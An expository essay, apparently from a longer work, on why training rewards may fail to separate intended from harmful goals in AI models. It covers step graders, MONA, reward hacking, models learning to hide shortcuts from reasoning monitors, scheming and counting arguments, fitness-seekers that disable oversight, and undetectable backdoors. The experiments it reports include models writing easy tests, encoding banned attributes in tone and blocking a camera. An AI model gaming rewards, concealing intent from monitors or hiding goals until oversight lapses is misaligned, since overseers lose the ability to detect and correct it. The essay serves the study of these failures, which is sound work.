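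Each grader picked one solution from many for each problem. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A grader trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. The step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions, even though a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that a grader might score too highly. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step grader was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

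The two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller graders on the same solutions, which the large step grader labeled. The graders trained on step labels still did much better than those trained on result labels.

Part of their method resembles adversarial training of the grader instead of the system it grades. They mostly asked people to label solutions that the current grader rated highly but that reached wrong final answers, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

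Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produce a better judge. They did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what a model learns when that judge gives the rewards.

### When an early step improves a later grade

An agent can get a good grade on every step and still cheat if one step makes a later grade easier to earn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and present a training method designed against it. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high return, where at least two steps were necessary for that return and neither was sufficient alone.

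Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow, so an early action that corrupts a later grade becomes more likely. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each action credit only for its own grade,

r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the action, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent acts, the overseer grades the action without seeing its consequences, and the update uses only that grade. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

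The first test used two-step coding tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Gemini wrote ten tests for a task described in words, and another model graded whether each test was valid and correct. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. If the task is to recognize triangles with two equal sides, for example, a model can write ten tests with such triangles and then a program that always answers yes.

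Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and bad programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests the researchers held back. Both versions of the model received the same grades for each step.

Those grades ignored whether the tests covered the task, so easy tests and thorough ones earned about the same for the first step. MONA therefore removed the reward for writing easy tests but did not penalize them. The reward gap D for the first step went from negative to roughly zero. When the rewards are tied, the result depends on what the model already tends to do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cheats for reasons other than its reward may keep cheating.

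In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

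In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's grade, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it had tended not to mention it even before training. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per move, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in. Suppose the honest method takes 10 moves and earns 0.90, while the dishonest one takes 25 and earns 1.75. Ordinary training then favours blocking the camera. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from the reward that an honest agent could still expect. A good first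 move leaves nine moves and gets an approval of 0.91, while a move towards the camera might leave eleven and get 0.89, so an agent that considers only the approval for its current move makes the good one.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a test that showed no difference between the two training methods. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of signalling their limits, including coded opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both methods.

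### The cost of MONA

MONA depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. If approval instead equals the future reward that an expert's policy would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In practice, the overseer will fail to see the value of some good actions. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant, and MONA would probably have discouraged it.

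When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid experiment, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to do the task well, but this made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without cheating at some intermediate setting. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they consider the risk from unexpected strategies still small compared with the possible loss in performance.

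MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that checks for the ten test inputs and returns the stored answers. The overseer has to catch that by reading the code, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

Approval also must not depend on what actually happens next. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used the result as approval. The model learned to influence the copy through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

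Many automated ways of grading steps depend on outcomes in this way. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers now generate many step labels automatically, and for agents they often estimate an action's value from the eventual result. Such grades can again reward an early step that makes a later cheat possible. The paper also points out that a grader trained on step labels is itself a model that can be gamed. It proposes replacing such graders with programmed checks on the inputs and outputs of each part of a program. These checks are harder to fool, but a function with stored answers may still pass them if it takes in and returns the right kinds of data.

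### Penalizing what a model writes

Models sometimes state in their written reasoning that they are about to cheat, which is a reason to grade that reasoning. However, penalizing such statements may teach a model to leave them out. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is trained to make money and starts sending malicious software. A scanner would probably catch this at first, but if training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner finds something, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria.

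In March 2025, Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers reported this effect for written reasoning. When they penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it could learn to stop mentioning the intention and keep cheating.

Google later found similar evidence in its own training. In a small run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

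If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Those it didn't acknowledge rose from about 11 to 46, while those it acknowledged fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore a change in what the model wrote. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google writes in the same report that it avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that it can keep using the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

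### When to grade reasoning anyway

Accidentally grading a model's reasoning in a small share of samples may do little harm. SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* ("OpenAI detects an error in GPT-5 and rules out immediate safety risks") reports that OpenAI had accidentally graded the reasoning of several GPT-5 models. In one case, training had rewarded useful reasoning in under 0.6% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no significant loss in its ability to monitor the models. This is compatible with Google's result, because OpenAI's errors affected few samples and did not directly penalize the model for admitting to shortcuts.

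However, reasoning can be incomplete even when it isn't graded. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) ("AI writes false justifications for its own answers") describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a later paper, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava dispute this measure because a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

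Reading the reasoning can make an overseer worse at catching violations. Exame also describes a simulated security test by UK AISI where GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible explanation for a bad action can evidently mislead a model that is checking it, though OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records there were. In other experiments, the reasoning helped overseers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

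Developers can also train a model's reasoning to be more open. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe a Scale AI method that teaches models to state when a cue in the prompt is influencing them. For example, the prompt might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, in a setting where answering A earns reward even when it is wrong. The models still learned to exploit such cues. Ordinary models usually did not admit it, but those trained to be open almost always did, which gives the overseer a chance to find the shortcut.

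The risk from grading a text depends on whether the model can hide a bad step and still succeed. Leaving a necessary step out of a mathematics solution usually makes the solution worse, so grading the steps mostly rewards better mathematics. But a coding agent can leave the words "I will store the test answers" out of its private reasoning and do just as well. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model could often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but did worse on hard tasks when it did. This suggests that reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning out.

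Developers should therefore grade steps that are part of the product, but not penalize reasoning they rely on to detect cheating. They can still use that reasoning to find and fix the task flaws that let cheating earn reward. Google follows roughly this policy, and according to thezvi, such practices do not yet seem to have made monitoring much less useful, although other developments have made it harder.

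### Distinguishing goals without new situations

Process supervision mainly helps with the first of the three conditions for a harmful goal to lose, because grading the steps can turn an ordinary training task into a distinguishing case.

Whether grading the steps makes the grades more accurate depends on the task. A wrong line of algebra can be easier to spot than a wrong answer to a problem nobody has solved. But Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can measure how much power a computer chip uses, while judging each decision in its design takes an expert. An overseer who doesn't understand the steps may reward steps that look conventional over ones that work.

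Process supervision does not ensure that an update removes the harmful goal. A coding model that loses points for a visible list of stored answers may start solving the task properly, or it may disguise the list. In Google's accidental experiment, the model learned to stop mentioning many of the shortcuts it still used.

Process supervision also cannot separate goals that lead to the same steps. If two goals produce the same actions and written words, equally often, in every training case, any grade based on them has the same average for both goals, so D is zero however closely the overseer looks. MONA-style approval does not change this, because the overseer approves the same actions equally. An overseer with reliable tools for reading the network's internals might find a difference, but one who grades only behaviour in CoinRun would still need a level where the coin is somewhere else.

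## Goals that never show during training

Some harmful goals may never reduce a model's reward in training, whether the overseer grades results or steps. A goal is unexpressed if no case in training distinguishes it from the intended goal. For example, a model might want to control as much computing power as possible over the coming decades, and understand that its developers will retrain it if they notice. It would then do its assigned tasks well while they are watching, just as a model with the intended goal would.

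### Why reward cannot break the tie

The argument for a limit on training has two premises: reward affects a model only through the grades its behaviour receives, and two goals that lead to the same graded behaviour on every training input earn the same grades. Reward therefore gives training no basis for favouring either goal, and D remains zero however long training lasts.

"Behaviour" here includes the model's steps and written reasoning if the overseer grades them. The argument does not apply if the overseer grades something other than behaviour, such as the network's internal activity or its predicted response to a pseudo-input.

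If the argument is right, something other than reward determines which of several equally rewarded goals a model learns. It could be the text the model learned from earlier, the features its network picks up most easily, or the order of its training. A head start can also matter, since the leading policy in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture model can extend its lead over one that earns the same reward.

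A harmful goal is not likely just because it would earn the same reward as the intended one. Countless harmless oddities would earn that reward too. For example, training would not remove a disposition to answer in Latin when someone writes from Mars, but nobody expects a model to have it. An argument that a harmful goal is likely also needs a reason why training would produce it.

A harmful goal can become more likely because training fails to screen it out, even if training doesn't favour it over the intended goal. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having the intended goal, a 10% chance of having a harmful goal that never shows during training, and a 60% chance of having a goal that causes visible misbehaviour. If training eliminates the visible misbehaviour and leaves the odds between the other two goals unchanged, the chance of the intended goal rises to 75% and that of the harmful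 one to 25%. Both are now two and a half times as likely as before.

### Whether a hidden goal needs practice

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a malign failure cannot come from a part of the network that training never uses. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, makes a part competent only by improving what it does on training inputs, so a part that does nothing on those inputs cannot become intelligent. A network that competently pursues a harmful goal must therefore use parts that also run in training, where different conditions lead them to behave well.

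Christiano imagined aliens who train humans to solve mathematics problems and, over several generations, remove everyone who refuses. The remaining humans always do the work, so testing them reveals nothing. But aliens who could read their thoughts might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

This is a good argument against a dormant module, since an elaborate plan for seizing power is unlikely to sit unused in a network and then work the first time. But a capable model does not need such a module, because it practises planning, programming and predicting people on ordinary tasks. A long-term goal could also be active throughout training, as the reason the model does its work. Christiano's argument gives some hope that an inspector who can read the network's activity would find such a goal, since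 it should leave traces on ordinary training data. The argument does not make D positive. He also warned that developers who repeatedly train against what they find with their tools may remove only the failures they can understand.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how disuse might remove a long-term goal. A model that behaves well only as a means to a later end has to check whether good behaviour is still its best strategy. In training it always is, so the model never uses its mechanisms for acting otherwise, and they may atrophy. The model would then pursue good performance in training for its own sake. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* raises a similar possibility, that training keeps the conclusion "do well in training" but discards the goal from which the model derived it.

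Either process could remove the long-term goal without replacing it with the intended one. Disuse may also fail to remove the goal, because unused machinery doesn't reduce reward. It disappears only if something else degrades it, such as a penalty on large parameters or updates that reuse the same parameters for other tasks.

The limit on reward also creates a problem for a model that is hiding its goal, an objection Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. Once a model behaves well for strategic reasons, its behaviour in training no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. A model whose goal is to make paperclips earns the same reward as one whose goal is to make staples, so later updates might turn one goal into the other. A model that hides its goal to protect it from change may therefore fail, and if it foresees this, it has less reason to hide.

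The model could still have a motive to hide its goals if it expected later AI systems to share its values, or if it cared about surviving even after its goals changed. But these explanations require more specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any long-term goal would lead the model to hide.

### Effects on cases outside training

An update on one situation also affects others, because the network uses the same parameters everywhere. The REINFORCE formula shows how. After an update on action a in situation s, the probability of an action a′ in an unseen situation s′ changes by approximately

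Δ ln π(a′ | s′) ≈ α · G · [∇ ln π(a | s) · ∇ ln π(a′ | s′)]

The product in brackets is positive if the same parameter changes make both actions more likely, in which case rewarding a also makes a′ more likely. If the product is zero, the update does not affect a′, and if it is negative, the update makes a′ less likely. The product depends on the network and not on the reward, so two models that behave identically in training can change differently elsewhere.

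Training on visible cases can weaken an unexpressed goal even if the reward never distinguishes that goal from the intended one. The advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* show that training can have broad, helpful effects beyond the cases it covers, while emergent misalignment shows that such effects can also be harmful. In both cases, researchers could measure the effects only because the behaviour appeared in some test.

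Spillover is less likely to help if a model behaves well for strategic reasons. The update strengthens whatever produced the good behaviour, which in such a model includes planning towards its long-term goal. The same planning could lead to a very different action once the model has a real chance to take control.

Developers may have a better chance of training against such a goal early on. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model with a long-term goal will sometimes sacrifice reward if it does not yet understand how its training works. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold it collects within an hour, but its goal is to get as much gold as possible over all time. It might spend the hour building a mine that starts producing the next day, which would lose it reward, so training would act against the goal.

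Once the model understands that low reward will lead to changes in its goals, it collects the gold within the hour, so developers can no longer use the mine to distinguish its goal from the intended one. Adversarial training against long-term goals would have to come before this point. Carlsmith notes that developers may not be able to tell or control when the model reaches it, and that a model may already understand its training when the long-term goal forms. With language models, there may be little or no time for such training, since they can learn about AI training from ordinary text before they are trained with rewards.

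### What a hidden goal costs

The harmful goal also earns less reward than the intended one if it makes a model slightly worse at its tasks. Carlsmith thinks it may, because a model that behaves well for strategic reasons has extra reasoning to do. It has to conclude that good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether a real opportunity to act on that goal has arrived.

He offers a toy calculation in which a network has 1,000 layers and can do just under 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input. If the network needs ten steps to conclude that it should perform well, and cannot start on its task until then, it loses about 0.1% of its computation.

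If that also reduced the reward by 0.1% of a maximum of 1, D would be 0.001. In the mixture model with two policies, the intended goal would then need about 54,000 units of time to go from 50% to 99%, ten times as long as with a gap of 0.01. Even this weak pressure disappears if the model can do the extra reasoning alongside its task or remember the conclusion, and Carlsmith acknowledges both possibilities.

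The extra work of checking for opportunities to act on a hidden goal is harder to avoid. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a coup in a police state where officers constantly stage fake chances to rebel. Developers can make this checking harder by giving the model less time, making it plan in writing, and building more convincing traps. A model that tries to sabotage its developers' work must also avoid getting caught, and it will often lose reward.

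A capable and patient model can avoid most of this training's effects by behaving perfectly until it sees an unmistakable signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Carlsmith replies that such a model would meanwhile do useful safety and security work for its developers. That work might prevent the opportunity the model is waiting for.

### Which of the tied motivations wins

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, describes what selection can and cannot determine. It represents the possible effects of an AI model's actions as a causal chain. In a simplified version, actions lead to good test results, which lead to reward. Reward leads to influence over what the deployed model does, and this influence can lead to lasting power.

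Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motivation that can all earn the maximum reward. The families differ in which part of this chain they aim for.

| Family | What it aims for | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Seize control of the grading process |
| Schemers | A long-term goal that influence helps to achieve | Disable oversight once this is safe |
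| Kludges | A patchwork of narrow aims, such as passing tests and flattering users | Carry on with the same habits |

All three would behave in roughly the same way in training, including exploiting faulty tests. A model with the intended goal earns as much reward as they do only if the rewards are correct, because an honest model earns less wherever cheating raises the reward.

Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for the factors that determine which of several equally successful motivations a model develops. Simplicity may make kludges less likely, because a single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations. Schemers may be less likely because they need extra reasoning. Fitness-seekers are therefore a plausible outcome, though Redwood Research considers it far from certain that they will arise.

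Some fitness-seekers would want high reward in the current episode, and developers could probably catch these by testing whether they accept a truthful offer to set their own reward in an isolated system. A fitness-seeker that wants to remain in use would refuse, since accepting could get it replaced. If developers keep training until no model fails such tests, they may be left with models that have the intended goal and models that deliberately hide other goals. As in the example with the 75% and 25% chances, hidden goals become more common because training has removed the goals that the tests can detect.

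A harmful goal could also form after training, too late for any training case to distinguish it from the intended one. Redwood Research argues that a model's desire for reward may not survive much reflection, because it gives little guidance once the model controls its own reward. A small concern for the long term might then take over, since long-term goals give the model a reason to shape its own future motives.

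### The dispute over counting goals

The best-known argument for expecting hidden goals is that so many are possible. In Carlsmith's strict version, the goals that earn full reward directly are quite specific, such as collecting gold coins within the episode. A schemer, which is a model that performs well in order to gain power later, could want almost anything, including paperclips, staples or happiness. On this argument, more schemers than non-schemers earn full reward, so training will probably produce a schemer.

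Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because training might favour one kind of model over another. Similarly, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has had ordinary training on long, realistic tasks.

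A related argument is that training may favour simple goals, and some of the many possible long-term goals are probably simpler than the intended one. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, and a capable model needs that concept anyway to understand its task. The model then only has to mark the concept as its goal, which would take 50 bits if it had 2^50 concepts to choose from. He guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning uses more resources than a simpler goal saves, although he admits that his figures for computation and capacity are hard to compare.

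In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 addition problems, each with two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give wrong answers to other problems, yet trained networks learn to add.

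In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to get the training data right and other data wrong. These networks scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%, yet their parameters were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%. The bad solutions were therefore within reach, but training evidently does not pick at random among the solutions that fit. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers does not indicate the chance of getting one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

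They are right about the strict count, but the evidence from addition has little bearing on unexpressed goals. A network that has only memorized its training problems fails on new ones of the same kind. A model with an unexpressed harmful goal does well on new problems, just as a model with the intended goal does. Good results on new cases therefore show that training finds general solutions, but not whether the model learned the intended goal or a harmful one.

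Belrose and Pope also question whether goals exist apart from behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. If the dots around it are nearly always flies, natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think this does not matter, because evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is a fair answer for a frog that stays in its pond, but it does not help if someone scatters black beads on the water or moves the coin in CoinRun, because different aims then lead to different behaviour.

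Commenters on the essay defended a different count, which weights each solution by how readily training finds it. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One commenter argued that this count still favours bad goals, because "pursue some goal, and behave well until it is safe to stop" is compatible with any goal. A second replied that the prediction then comes entirely from the weighting, and the counting adds nothing. The second commenter also pointed out that a few altered CoinRun levels taught agents to get the coin, although countless strange rules would have fitted those levels too. However, those agents trained on levels that distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one, and they were far too simple to scheme.

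The result of a count also depends on how one describes the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

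The number of possible schemer goals would matter little if they earned less reward than other goals. Carlsmith calculates that even with 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each halve the remaining possibilities would be enough to offset that ratio. A large training run may involve more than a million updates. But if the goals earn exactly the same reward, updates can't rule out schemer goals this way, so the starting odds matter far more.

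*Scheming AIs* also describes how training could actively select for scheming. Suppose a model understands its training but still has a proxy goal that sometimes loses reward. Turning it into a schemer would raise its reward, because a schemer works out what the overseer wants and does it. D would be positive, but only relative to the flawed proxy, because turning the model towards the intended goal would raise its reward just as much.

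The outcome then depends on which change is easier to make in small steps that each improve the reward. Carlsmith thinks schemer goals may be common enough for one to be close to the model's current goal. But he also expects earlier training to have left the model close to the intended goal, since it had to perform reasonably well before it could scheme. Nobody has measured these distances in a real model, and the estimates of 25% and 0.1% are personal judgements.

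### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use cryptography to prove that bad behaviour can stay hidden from every practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, then sells customers advice on how to change a few minor details of their applications so that the program approves them.

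One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company can add this backdoor to any model, which then changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the key, no efficient method of trying inputs will find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An adversary searching for bad inputs would therefore find only those that the original model also handles badly. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make this kind of backdoor survive further training by gradient descent.

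This version stays hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues give two other constructions that stay hidden even from someone who has every parameter and all the training data. They apply to simple models, including networks with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Telling the result from an honestly trained model would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. One construction relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the problem of finding a planted pattern in random data.

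The theorems show that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs can reveal every bad behaviour the model might have. They concern backdoors that a malicious trainer plants deliberately, so they are no evidence that ordinary training would ever produce one or that hidden goals are likely.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly preserve differences between their inputs. The trainer chooses the matrix so that adding a secret pattern to any input barely changes the output. When the compression is strong, even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from one without the backdoor. This backdoor is narrower than a harmful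 goal, since it only makes the network give nearly the same output for very different inputs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for triggers that a model learns only from labelled examples. If training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training, and training cannot install a trigger that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

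This makes it less plausible that training on examples would accidentally give a model a cryptographically protected trigger. But the defender in Kaneko's theorem already has correctly labeled examples of the trigger, and nobody has such examples for a goal that never shows during training.

Attacks on cryptography in 2026 have not undermined the assumptions behind Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor construction. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, which two encryption standards use. The algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A review group of cryptographers concluded that it falls far short of breaking the current standards, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really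 just break data encryption?* The result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, but three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which the backdoor construction relies on.

In August, Daniel Simon posted a draft that claimed to give a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by three other researchers that the algorithm takes exponential time. The backdoor based on signatures is even less vulnerable to new attacks, because it only requires that some signature scheme be secure. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but a malicious trainer could have used a different one.

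### Settling the tie before reward acts

If reward cannot separate two goals, developers can try to make the intended one more likely before reinforcement learning begins, for example by changing the text about AI that a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2025), Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AIs raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

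In the mixture model, this amounts to changing the starting weights. If the intended goal starts ten times as likely as a harmful one that earns the same reward, reward will not reverse that lead. However, the experiment did not test an unexpressed goal. The score measures behavior in situations that researchers can write down, where a model that hides its goal would also do well.

Inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training, changes how a model can interpret what training rewards. In October 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added an instruction to speak Spanish. After training, without the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. In another paper that month, Nevan Wichers and colleagues applied the method to code that passes the given tests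 but fails on other inputs. Asking for such code during training made the models less likely to write it unasked.

Redwood Research suggests why permitting exploits in the instructions might help when rewards are faulty. Normally, an honest model loses reward by refusing to exploit a flawed test. If the instructions permit the exploit, an honest model can use it and earn as much as a dishonest one, though equal reward doesn't ensure that the model learns the intended goal.

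Inoculation also requires developers to know which behaviour to ask for, and they can't name it if the goal never shows during training. Tan and colleagues reported that inoculation helped against planted backdoors, but their training data contained both the trigger and the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the added instruction, which suggests that inoculation can itself create a trigger.

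*Model Spec Midtraining* comes closest to testing whether earlier training can determine which of two equally rewarded goals a model learns. Li and colleagues could confirm that the documents had changed their models' values because they knew which values to look for and could ask questions that revealed them. To check for an unexpressed harmful goal in the same way, developers would need a situation in which the model would reveal it.
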